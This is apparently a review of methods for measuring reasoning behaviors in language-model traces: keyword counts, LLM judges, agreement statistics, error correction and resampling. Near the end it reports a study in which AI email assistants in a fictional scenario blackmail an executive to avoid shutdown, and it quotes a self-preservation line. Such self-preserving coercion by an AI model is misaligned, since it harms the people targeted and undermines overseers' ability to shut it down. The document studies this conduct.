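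That is probably true of some responses, but the printed examples are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. One is a solution to a problem about averages of multiples, presented as verification and backtracking without keywords, but it includes "Let's try again", which is on the list. In another, the geometry solution discussed in the previous section, the supposed implicit verification is ordinary calculation.

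The result also depends on which words are on the list. Three of the four DeepSeek-Math solutions in the paper contain "Let's check", and "check" is on DeepSeek's list but not among the keywords that *SimpleRL-Zoo* names. A different list might have shown a rise, so the comparison is stronger evidence against this list than against keywords in general. It also doesn't show how much of the rise in GPT-4o's labels was real, since GPT-4o makes mistakes too.

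Comparisons between models are riskier because models tend to use different words. Liu and colleagues found "double-check" and "re-examine" mostly in Qwen2.5 models and "think again" in Llama models, while the DeepSeek models they tested never used "re-examine". Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B is an extreme case in Kou and colleagues' data. It uses "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, but "perhaps" 28.1 times and "but" 98.3 times.

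Counting keywords such as "wait" or "but" is a poor way to measure how often this model checks its work. A count of "wait" would suggest that the model hardly ever reconsiders. A list that includes "but" would get about one hit for every ten tokens, which is far too many for each to be a separate reconsideration.

### Where keywords are the right tool

Keywords work best for claims about wording. A researcher asking where a model picked up the word "wait" wants to count occurrences of the word itself, so precision and recall are close to perfect. Kou and colleagues ask this question and state that their counts capture wording, not the behavior behind it.

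Keyword lists also work well on very large samples, especially for showing that a word is rare or absent. In the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a zero-RL model, Kou and colleagues found "wait" 4 times in 2,379,766 tokens. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 tokens would contain no "wait" about 85 percent of the time, so a small sample couldn't distinguish a very rare word from an absent one. When a search finds nothing in n tokens, a common rule of thumb is that the true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The base model wrote no "wait" in 424,454 tokens, which gives an upper limit of about 0.007 per 1,000 tokens. The rule assumes that occurrences are independent, but one response may contain many of them, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

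Keywords are also useful for following a training run, because a script can count them in the output of every saved version of the model as soon as it is ready. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tracked words and phrases such as "Wait" and "let me start over" through two training phases in *Self-Distillation Zero*. In the first phase, they fine-tuned a model on its own failed attempts, each followed by a sentence beginning "Wait, this response is not correct" and then a corrected solution. The keywords became much more frequent, as expected, since the training text contained them. In the second phase, they trained the model to match the predictions of a copy that was given the model's attempt and whether it was right. The keywords became rarer and the responses shorter, while accuracy continued to improve.

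He and colleagues tested whether the model had lost the ability to revise in the second phase, as the keyword count alone might suggest. They showed the model its first attempt, told it whether the answer was correct, and asked for a revision. Revising raised accuracy by 5.0 points after the first phase and 5.3 after the second. They conclude that the model had internalized some of its revising, but the test supports only the narrower claim that the model could still correct an answer when told it was wrong. It doesn't show whether the model still noticed its errors unprompted, which the keywords were supposed to track.

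## Labeling steps with a language-model classifier

Keyword lists miss checks that aren't explicitly stated, and they can't distinguish a check from a change of approach. A language model can often identify these checks and make that distinction because it can compare a passage with a written definition. Many researchers therefore use a language model as a judge to label the steps.

Most of these pipelines have the same stages. A script or a model splits the trace into steps, unless the judge will read it whole. The researcher writes a prompt with the definitions, usually some examples, and an instruction to reply in a fixed format, such as a number between two tags or a JSON list. A script then sends the prompt and the trace to the judge, extracts the labels from the reply, and adds them up across all the traces.

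### One count per trace

Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count each behavior using a separate prompt that included examples of it. They set the model's temperature to 0 so that its answers would vary as little as possible, and limited each reply to 512 tokens. The traces were short, at most 1,024 tokens.

Other teams can easily reuse this design. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) used it to compare five versions of a Qwen model, each given different instructions during reinforcement learning, such as to plan first or to write code. In their prompts, they show the judge a problem and a response, ask whether the response contains the behavior, and request a count, with 0 for none.

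The examples in those prompts still come from number puzzles like Countdown. But the team also applied the prompts to competition mathematics and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the judge had to recognize a check in a chemistry problem from examples about arithmetic. The verification prompt is also slightly inconsistent, because it lists "Too high!" and "This works!" as implicit verification but then specifies instances where the response "explicitly checks the current result". A judge could reasonably count such remarks or leave them out.

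The main weakness of this design is that the judge returns only a number. If it reports seven checks, nobody can see which passages it counted, and a second judge could also report seven after counting different ones. Because each behavior has its own question, the judge might also count "Wait, 2 is not 8. Go back" once as verification and again as backtracking. The researcher may want both counted, but the totals don't show how often this happened. These problems probably get worse with longer traces, since the judge has to keep count over much more text.

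### One label per step

*Apriel-Reasoner* used two calls to GPT-5.4 instead. The first splits the trace into numbered steps, copied word for word, and adds a short note of each step's conclusion. The second assigns a type to each numbered step. A reader can trace every counted verification back to its passage and dispute the label. A script can also join the steps and compare them with the original trace to check whether GPT-5.4 dropped any text.

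That comparison is worth running because judges may stop early on long traces. The segmentation prompt includes instructions for GPT-5.4 not to stop at the first final answer and, if it can't cover the whole trace, to return as much as it can from the beginning. A partial result would omit the end of the trace, where models often recheck or repeat their answers. This would be more likely with longer traces, and in this study responses to the 2025 AIME problems averaged about 16,600 tokens for the model before reinforcement learning and 11,300 for the model after it.

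GPT-5.4's choice of step boundaries also affects how to interpret a finding about length. The two models' traces had similar numbers of steps, but the trained model used about 35 percent fewer tokens per step in its correct responses. The team concluded that training had taught it to express each step more concisely. This may be right, but the result would be the same if GPT-5.4 tended to split any trace into roughly the same number of steps. Splitting the traces again by a fixed rule, such as one step per sentence, would help distinguish the two explanations.

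Splitting the trace with a model is also expensive, because the model has to write out the whole trace again. For a trace of 16,600 tokens, asking four questions about the whole trace requires the judge to read about 66,000 tokens and write very few. The two-call design requires it to read about 33,000 tokens, if the second call includes the full text, and write at least 16,600. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the two-call design costs as much as reading about 116,000 tokens, nearly twice the cost of the four questions. Splitting the text into sentences with a script removes most of the extra cost, and labeling the steps in a single call can then be cheaper than asking four questions about the whole trace.

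If the judge gives each step only one label, no step counts toward two behaviors, but a behavior that spans two steps can still count twice. In the Countdown trace, for example, a judge might label both the rejection of 2 and the new attempt as backtracking. The researcher can merge neighboring steps with the same label before counting, but this would also count two separate checks in a row as one.

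### A prompt and its output

The following prompt is a compact version of the step design. Unlike the one in *Apriel-Reasoner*, it allows several labels per step and requires evidence.

```
You will see a problem and the numbered steps of an attempt to solve it.
For each step, give every label that applies:

verification: compares a result already obtained with a rule,
    a condition or a second calculation
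backtracking: abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an
    earlier point to try another
subgoal: names an intermediate target before working on it
backward: works from the desired result toward the given facts

Announcing a check without making one is not verification.
For each label, copy the words in the step that justify it.
If no label applies, leave the labels empty.
Reply only with a JSON list that has one entry for every step.
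```

For the five-step Countdown trace, a judge that followed these instructions might return this:

```
[
  {"step": 1, "labels": {
      "subgoal": "I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3",
      "backward": "32 is 8 times 4, so I need 8"}},
  {"step": 2, "labels": {}},
  {"step": 3, "labels": {"verification": "2 is not 8"}},
  {"step": 4, "labels": {"backtracking": "Go back: 30 − 25 = 5"}},
  {"step": 5, "labels": {"verification": "8 × 4 = 32"}}
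]
```

The script would count two verifications and one of each other behavior. A whole-trace judge could give the same four counts, but this output also lets readers check individual labels. For example, the words quoted for step 5 only repeat a product from step 1, so a reader with a stricter definition can remove that label and recount without running the judge again.

### Safeguards

Asking the classifier to quote its evidence from the step makes invented evidence easier to catch, because a script can search the step for the quoted words and reject the label if they aren't there. A match doesn't show that the label is right, since the classifier can quote a real sentence and misinterpret it.

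Some researchers combine the judge with a keyword search, as Liu and colleagues did when they looked for self-reflection in base models. Sending only the search hits to the judge saves money, but it misses any checks that don't contain a keyword. Researchers can also test whether a result depends on the prompt's wording by writing the prompt in several ways and reporting the range of counts. For example, backtracking might double after training under one wording but stay the same under another.

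The researcher also has to decide what to do when the judge's reply is invalid, for example because it breaks off halfway through a list. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, count such a reply as zero. They train models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence, and a judge's scores form part of the reward. For one score, the judge lists the details in the problem and marks whether the trace accounts for each:

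coverage = details the trace accounts for / details the judge listed

If the judge returns no valid list, coverage is zero. This is sensible for a reward because the model can't gain by writing text the judge fails to process.

In a study that only counts behaviors, recording a judge failure as zero is riskier because it looks the same as a trace with no backtracking. Suppose 950 traces contain an average of three instances of backtracking, and 50 very long ones contain an average of twelve. The true average is 3.45. If the judge fails on all the long traces, scoring them as zero gives 2.85, and leaving them out gives 3.0. Taveekitworachai and colleagues left out responses when they couldn't parse the judge's reply, but these were less than 0.05 percent of the total, so the choice hardly mattered. When failures are more common, researchers should report how many there were and how long the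 affected traces were.

If researchers use a judge for both training and measurement, a model can also learn to write in a way that the judge scores highly without reasoning any differently. Salimi and colleagues had a language model score backtracking, which they didn't reward directly. In one model, the average backtracking score rose from 0.69 to 0.93 when they rewarded only correct answers, and to 1.09 when they added the judge's other scores to the reward. They acknowledge that the evaluation may be circular, because similar judgments shaped the training, and they recommend human evaluation.

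### Letting a model propose the categories

In all of these designs the researcher chooses the behaviors in advance, so the judge can't report one that nobody thought to include. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had a language model propose the categories instead. Their method compares two reasoning models at a time:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge, reads one trace from each model on the same question. It then names and defines the differences it finds.
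2. The judge labels more traces with these categories. It records either whether each category is present or how many sentences belong to it.
3. A simple statistical classifier learns to predict from these labels which model wrote a trace.
4. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the judge reads that pair and proposes more categories. The process normally stops after 20 rounds without a new one.

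The team gave the models code names, such as "Omelet", so that the judge couldn't use what it already knew about them. This would also be useful with a fixed list, especially when a judge compares traces from before and after training.

They also trained the same kind of classifier on labels from Gandhi and colleagues' scheme. In one set of tests, they paired the Nvidia model AceReason-Nemotron-14B with each of five other models on five datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over those 25 comparisons. Guessing would score 50 percent.

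| Categories | Presence only | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scheme (Gandhi and colleagues) | 60% | 77% |
| Proposed by the judge (Chen and colleagues) | 72% | 85% |

The proposed categories did better than the fixed scheme in both columns. But recording frequency helped more than changing the categories, and the fixed scheme with frequencies beat the proposed categories without them. The models in these tests seem to differ a lot in how often they use familiar behaviors. Some comparisons are rough because the AIME test set had only 15 questions.

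Accuracy here is how often the classifier correctly identifies the model that wrote a trace, so it doesn't show whether the labels are correct. A category that the judge consistently misapplies can still help the classifier if the mistakes are more common in one model's traces than in the other's.

The proposed categories can still reveal behaviors that a fixed scheme would obscure. On a test of code understanding, the method found that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checked whether its answer was in the requested format. A judge with only the four usual labels might well label this as verification, which would overstate how often the model checked its reasoning.

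Letting the judge choose the categories makes results harder to compare. It chooses categories that separate one pair of models on one dataset, so it may leave out a behavior that both models use equally often. A different pair gets a different list, and even repeated runs on the same pair can produce different names and definitions. Chen and colleagues ran the method five times on one pair and obtained 93 categories, which they grouped into 17 themes. Most themes appeared in at least four of the runs, so the method found similar behaviors each time, but the exact definitions varied, and counts depend on them. The lists also aren't fully independent of earlier work, because the prompt gives verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining as examples.

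A researcher can partly avoid this problem by using the method to find candidate behaviors, then applying one fixed set of definitions to every model in the study.

### Why the judge and the prompt must stay fixed

Taveekitworachai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a newer model, GPT-4.1 mini. If their models appear to backtrack more than those in the Stanford study, the change of judge could be the reason. The same problem can arise within one paper. Gandhi and colleagues labeled traces with GPT-4o-mini but used Qwen2.5-32B for a sample of 200,000 documents from mathematical training data, partly to control the cost. A difference between the counts in the documents and those in the traces could therefore come partly from the different judges.

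A product name isn't enough to identify a judge, because a company can update the model behind the name or withdraw it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues give the dated version, gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, which is more precise. Judges with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.3 70B, are safer because other researchers can keep a copy and run it years later. A researcher who changes judges partway through a study should relabel the earlier traces with the new judge.

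The full prompt belongs in the paper or in a permanent repository, because small mistakes in it can change what the judge counts. In the appendix by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, the prompts for subgoal setting and backward chaining appear under each other's headings. This is probably only a layout error, but if the team's script had the same mix-up, the two sets of results would be swapped. Readers can raise this possibility only because the team printed the prompts.

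## Checking labels against human readers

Keeping the judge and the prompt fixed makes counts repeatable, but a judge can repeat the same mistake in every trace. Researchers estimate how often the judge is wrong by having people label some of the same text and comparing the labels. Comparing several judges with each other can't replace this step, because language models may misread the text in the same way. Kou and colleagues report agreement among language models ("consistency") separately from agreement with people ("validity").

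### Running the comparison

A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Draw sentences at random from every model or checkpoint in the study. Within each, draw separately from sentences with a marker such as "wait" and from those without one.
2. Shuffle the sentences, and hide the judge's labels and the model's name from the readers.
3. Have at least two people label every sentence independently, using the same definitions as the judge.
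4. Measure how well the people agree with each other, then settle their disagreements to produce reference labels.
5. Compare the judge with the reference labels, separately for every model or checkpoint.

Most sentences in a trace contain no backtracking, so a simple random sample of 100 might include only a few cases. Drawing half the sample from sentences with markers usually produces more, but the researcher must then weight each half by its group's share of all sentences. If 9,500 of a model's 10,000 sentences have no marker and people label only 50 of them, each labeled sentence represents 190, so one labeling mistake changes the estimated rate by 1.9 percentage points.

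Readers who can see the judge's label may be more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of models that recommend items from catalogs, lists this as a weakness of its own labeling form, which showed the judge's label. Knowing which model wrote a trace can also bias readers, since someone who expects training to increase checking may look harder for it in traces from later in training. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) didn't tell readers the model's family and size, the checkpoint, the temperature or whether the answer was correct. They also gave readers practice traces with feedback and mixed in unmarked traces with known answers.

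Independent labels show whether readers can apply the definition consistently. If two careful readers disagree about a third of the sentences, no judge can match them both, and the researcher should probably rewrite the definition before looking for a better judge.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two readers give the same label. It is misleading for rare behaviors, because two people who seldom say yes will agree on most items just by both saying no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

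kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labelers would match if each kept its own overall rate of yes labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two readers look for backtracking in 1,000 sentences:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
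| Reader A: yes | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Reader A: no | 15 | 960 | 975 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The two readers agree on 970 of 1,000 sentences, or 97 percent. Each marks backtracking in 2.5 percent of sentences, so chance agreement is 0.025 × 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.975, or 0.9513. Kappa is (0.9700 − 0.9513) / (1 − 0.9513), or about 0.38. It is low because at least one reader found backtracking in 40 sentences, but both found it in only 10. If reader B had never marked backtracking, raw agreement would have been higher, at 97.5 percent, and kappa would have been 0.

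d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's data contain a real case. They had GPT-4o look for shifts in reasoning, in which a model explicitly reconsiders and then materially changes its plan. They tested five wordings of the prompt on 500 math traces at each of four points in training. The wordings agreed on 98.3 to 98.8 percent of labels, but average kappa was only 0.66 to 0.77. At the point with the lowest agreement, these figures imply that GPT-4o found shifts in about 2.5 percent of traces. They also imply that two wordings typically agreed on only about half of the traces that either one flagged.

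A few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when a behavior is rare, so Kou and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In one of their audits, where revisions were rare, their main judge had a kappa of 0.19 and an AC1 of 0.79. The higher figure isn't very reassuring, though, because in the example above, a reader B who never said yes would get an AC1 of about 0.97.

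### A judge that reversed a trend

A judge with a fairly high kappa can still get a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues tracked revisions through the zero-RL run of Olmo 3, defining a revision as a sentence that changes an earlier value, negates an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main judge, they found that revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences.

They then checked the judge on 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint, stratified by marker and by the output of a rule-based detector. A panel of ten people with PhD-level training in related fields labeled the sentences without seeing suggested answers and agreed on each label through discussion. The table gives the weighted share of sentences that contain a revision.

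| Source of the labels | Base model | Late checkpoint | Kappa with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

In the panel's labels, revisions became about twelve times as common, but in Qwen2.5-7B's labels they became half as common. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the panel's trend, although its kappa was only slightly higher than Qwen's. Researchers often describe a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial agreement, so a paper that used Qwen's labels and reported only their kappa of 0.64 would have seemed well validated while getting the direction of change wrong.

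Kappa can miss this problem because it combines the sentences from both checkpoints. Qwen2.5-7B labeled far too many base-model sentences as revisions, and such errors distort a trend when they are more common at one checkpoint than the other. Kou and colleagues had decided before the audit what to do if it didn't support the judge's labels, and they moved the revision-rate results out of the main text.

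The audit is small, and the size of the increase is unclear because the 95 percent interval for the human figure at the late checkpoint runs from 4.4 to 36.0 percent. No two panel members independently labeled the same examples, so their rate of disagreement is unknown. The paper also identifies the late checkpoint inconsistently, as the last one in the main text and as step 1,900 in the appendix. Kou and colleagues treat the audit as descriptive. It is good evidence that a plausible judge can fail in this way, but weaker evidence that revisions really increased during this run.

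### Recovering the true rate

A judge can go wrong by missing real instances or by labeling sentences it shouldn't. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real instances that the judge labels. Specificity is the share of other sentences it correctly leaves unlabeled, so 1 − specificity is its false-alarm rate. In another audit, of 40 passages that followed an inserted "Wait,", Qwen2.5-7B had a sensitivity of 26.8 percent and a specificity of 93.9 percent.

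The rate that a judge reports combines correct labels and false alarms:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that an imperfect judge tends to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. For example, a judge with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity will overestimate any true rate below 20 percent. Verification and backtracking are often rarer than that, so false alarms can inflate their counts even when the judge misses real cases.

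If the panel's rates are right, Qwen2.5-7B's false-alarm rate must have fallen between the checkpoints. Only 1.3 percent of the base model's sentences were revisions, so correct labels can explain at most 1.3 of the 26.0 points. The other 24.7 points imply a false-alarm rate of at least 25 percent. At the late checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B labeled 12.9 percent of all sentences as revisions, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 15 percent, even if it missed every real revision.

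Suppose real revisions double during training and the judge's sensitivity stays at 80 percent, but its false-alarm rate falls from 20 to 4 percent. The number of revisions it labels could then fall.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real revisions | 50 | 100 |
| Real revisions the judge finds | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | 190 | 36 |
| Observed rate | 23.0% | 11.6% |
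| Corrected with separate error rates | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 16.2% | −0.6% |

The observed rate halves although the true rate doubles. Correcting each checkpoint with its own error rates recovers the true rates. Using the average specificity of 88 percent for both checkpoints still shows a false decline and produces a negative rate.

Using different shared values would not fix the direction. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both observed rates and divides both by the same number, which is positive for any judge better than chance. The checkpoint with the higher observed rate therefore always has the higher corrected rate. Because the divisor is normally less than 1, the correction also makes the false decline larger.

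Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data when using judges to compare the accuracy of a Gemma model and a Qwen model on exam questions. In biology, a shared correction gave a confidently negative estimate when the true difference was positive. The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For one of them, Mistral Large, the divisor in the correction formula was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

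Fiedler recommends reporting this number, known as Youden's J, for every model, along with the difference between models and its uncertainty. A clear difference rules out using the same correction for those models. Finding no clear difference doesn't justify a shared correction, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference.

Researchers can easily assume, without testing it, that a judge's error rates on one set of texts also hold on another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used a judge to find similar pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers. The team estimated the judge's sensitivity from 70 pairs and its specificity from 94, all from a set built around AI reviews. They then applied the same error rates to pairs from two human reviewers, which they call a plausible but untested assumption.

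### How much text people need to read

Correcting each model's rate separately requires enough human labels for each model. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one catalog from three labels, and three of that catalog's four corrected rates fell below zero. In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity labels 30 percent of items positive. Narrowing the 95 percent interval for the corrected rate to less than 10 points then takes about 200 human labels, split equally between real positives and negatives. A study of eight checkpoints would need a similar set of labels for each one.

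For rare behaviors, it may be better to skip the correction and count the human labels. Suppose people label 200 random sentences from the "before training" column above and find 10 revisions. Correcting the judge with those labels gives a rate of 5 percent, plus or minus about 9 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Counting the labels directly gives the same rate, plus or minus about 3 points. The judge can process far more text, but the uncertainty about its false-alarm rate outweighs that advantage. A judge with very few false alarms would be more useful.

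Fiedler also tested PPI++, a method that starts with the rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it using the judge's labels on a larger sample. The method sets the weight of the judge's labels to reduce the uncertainty of the estimate. PPI++ was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction in the simulations, but it generally needs human labels for every model.

As with keyword counts, these intervals are too narrow if sentences from the same trace aren't independent. Kou and colleagues address this by repeatedly resampling whole problems, with all their traces, and recalculating the result each time.

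### Agreement in other studies

Published kappas for labels of this kind vary widely, and most come from small samples.

| Study | Judge and behavior | Human reference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, revisions | Panel consensus, three audits of 40 to 60 items | 0.19, 0.30 and 0.64 |
| Kou and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, revisions | Same audits | 0.63, 0.43 and 0.71 |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | GPT-4o, shifts in reasoning | Majority vote on 20 traces | 0.79 |
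| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | GPT-4o, shifts in reasoning | Individual readers, same traces | 0.51 on average |

The kappa of 0.79 is the highest figure in the table, but it comes from only 20 traces. GPT-4o matched the majority on 18 of them, and one more mismatch would have lowered kappa to about 0.69. Shifts also seem to have been unusually common in the sample. The reported agreement and kappa imply that roughly two in five of its traces were labeled as containing shifts, while shifts were rare in the full collection. Kappa could be lower on a typical mix of traces.

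The volunteers agreed with each other less than GPT-4o agreed with them. The average kappa between volunteers was 0.42, which suggests that the definition was hard to apply. GPT-4o matched the majority vote better than it matched any one volunteer, probably because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. The volunteers also had slightly different instructions from GPT-4o. They were told to say yes only if the model switched strategies, while GPT-4o's prompt also accepted the correction of an initial hypothesis.

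d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for missed cases by having people read 100 responses that contained no cue words. They found no shifts. By the 3/n rule of thumb, up to about 3 percent of such responses could still contain one. That is close to the 2.5 percent of traces in which GPT-4o seems to have found shifts, so the check can't rule out a large number of misses.

Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, tested a judge, GPT-4o-mini, on each of the four Stanford habits. They used it to compare traces in English with traces in the language of the question. Native speakers then counted the habits in 30 Hindi and 30 Malayalam examples, following the same instructions as the judge.

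| Behavior | Hindi: raw agreement and kappa | Malayalam: raw agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | 73% and 0.68 | 67% and 0.62 |
| Verification | 80% and 0.69 | 70% and 0.58 |
| Backtracking | 80% and 0.58 | 73% and 0.54 |
| Backward chaining | 83% and 0.52 | 87% and 0.52 |

Backward chaining has the highest raw agreement in both languages and the lowest kappa, probably because most traces contained none, so the person and the judge often agreed on a count of zero. Saji and colleagues don't report agreement between people, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the judge and how much from unclear definitions.

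GPT-4o-mini, the judge, counted more of all four habits in the English traces, but the paper doesn't give its error rates separately for English. If it misses more checks in Malayalam than in English, some of the difference in counts comes from the judge's errors.

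## Resampling to measure what a step does to the answer

Even perfect labels show only what a model wrote. To find out whether a check or a change of plan affected the answer, researchers use resampling. They cut the trace at a chosen step and let the model continue from there many times.

### The procedure

To test one step, a researcher does the following:

1. Cut the trace just before the step, keeping the question and everything the model had written up to that point.
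2. Let the model continue to a final answer 50 or 100 times, with the same sampling settings as in the original trace.
3. Put the step back and let the model continue the same number of times from just after it.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers.

To test every step, the researcher samples continuations from the points before and after each one. The point after one step is also the point before the next, so the same batch of continuations can be used in both comparisons. A 300-step trace has 301 such points, so sampling 50 continuations from each produces 15,050. Continuations from late in the trace are short, but if the average one is half as long as the trace, the model still has to write as much text as about 7,500 complete traces.

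When the model continues from before the step, it writes a different step or rewords the same one, and it can make up for a missing idea later. So resampling compares this step with whatever the model usually does at that point.

Some earlier researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, as in the invented test of 17 × 24. This takes less compute than resampling, but it underestimates steps that help only after more work. Bogdan and colleagues give an example in which the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from five digits of four bits each, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The share of continuations that end correctly falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, which introduces the plan to convert the number to decimal first. Forced answers miss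 the jump because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

### Resampling importance and counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues compare the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They call the result resampling importance:

resampling importance = sum over all answers a of p₀(a) × ln(p₀(a) / p₁(a))

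Here p₀(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the model continues from before the step, and p₁(a) is the share when it continues from after the step. The result is 0 if the step doesn't change the distribution of answers, and it grows as the two distributions differ more. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

This measure understates the effect of steps that the model was likely to write anyway. Suppose the model writes the same step in 80 percent of its continuations, and answers correctly 90 percent of the time when it writes that step but 40 percent of the time when it writes something else. Continuations sampled from before the step are then correct 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 percent, of the time. The measure shows the step improving accuracy by only 10 points, although writing it instead of an alternative improves accuracy by 50.

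Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, prove the general rule for exact repeats:

difference from other steps = measured difference / (1 − probability of writing the same step)

In the example, this is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.50.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore discard continuations in which the replacement means the same as the original sentence, and apply the same divergence formula to the rest. They call the result counterfactual importance. To compare meanings, they use an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists. A replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median for original sentences and their replacements in the dataset.

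With the median as the cutoff, about half of all replacements count as different, however much their meanings vary. The similarity score may also be a poor guide for calculations. "5 + 3 = 8" and "5 + 3 = 9" look nearly identical and probably have similar embeddings, but the second is an error that could make the final answer wrong. If the filter discards such replacements, it understates how much getting the calculation right matters.

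When the context almost determines the next sentence, there may also be too few replacements to compare, since only a handful of 100 continuations may contain a different sentence. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates based on fewer than about ten such continuations are unreliable.

### Which sentences mattered

The team studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 math problems and chose ten that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence, about 288,000 in total. They left out the part of each trace after the point where more than 98 percent of continuations gave the same answer.

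Plan generation and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance on average than fact retrieval or active computation. When the model was forced to answer immediately, active computation ranked first. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation can change the model's immediate answer even if an earlier plan had already made the calculation almost inevitable. The ranking was similar for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ten problems.

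In this study, self-checking sentences, the closest category to verification, had lower importance than uncertainty management sentences, in which the model expressed doubt or changed direction. Self-checking sentences tend to come in the second half of a trace, where the model has often settled on an answer. The published averages don't separate backtracking from other kinds of uncertainty management.

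A step can also change the rest of the trace without changing the answer. To measure this, the team compared how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared with and without an earlier sentence. In the trace about the 4s and 8s in a book's page numbers, the model reaches a difference of 89 and writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence made the model 32 percentage points more likely to next propose going through each step again. The model did check its work, but its final answer was still wrong.

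### Ideas that come back

Even after replacements with the same meaning are discarded, the model can still return to the idea ten sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two further measures to address this.

The first is resilience, or how many times a researcher has to remove an idea before it stops reappearing. The researcher resamples from the sentence and finds the sentence in the new continuation that is closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, the researcher cuts the trace at the matching sentence and resamples again. The score is the number of rounds in which the idea reappeared, up to a set limit.

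The second, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same divergence formula, but its comparison group contains only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

They applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They used 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Some of these traces contain statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival." These were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, and they usually did not reappear after one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher on this measure, whereas ordinary counterfactual importance was similar across the categories.

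Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are rationalizations and don't cause the blackmail, but they caution that their measures can't rule out self-preservation as a motive. The prompt for every continuation still includes the emails about the shutdown, so a model could act to prevent the shutdown without ever writing that it wants to survive.

The high score for plans also needs some caution, because a continuation that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. Keeping only those continuations selects cases in which the model went in another direction, so the measure itself produces some of a blackmail plan's apparent importance. The same selection would tend to raise the score for self-preservation statements if they usually accompanied blackmail, so their near-zero score is more convincing than the high score for plans.

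### Why handwritten edits had weaker effects

Researchers also test steps by inserting their own text, such as a doubt or a deliberate mistake. Macar and colleagues compared this with text the model had produced itself. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail traces. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different context. For the last group, they let the model continue from the insertion point many times and selected a sentence with the intended meaning.

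The first three kinds changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences resampled from the model at that exact point had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The model carried on without reacting to 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4 percent of the resampled ones.

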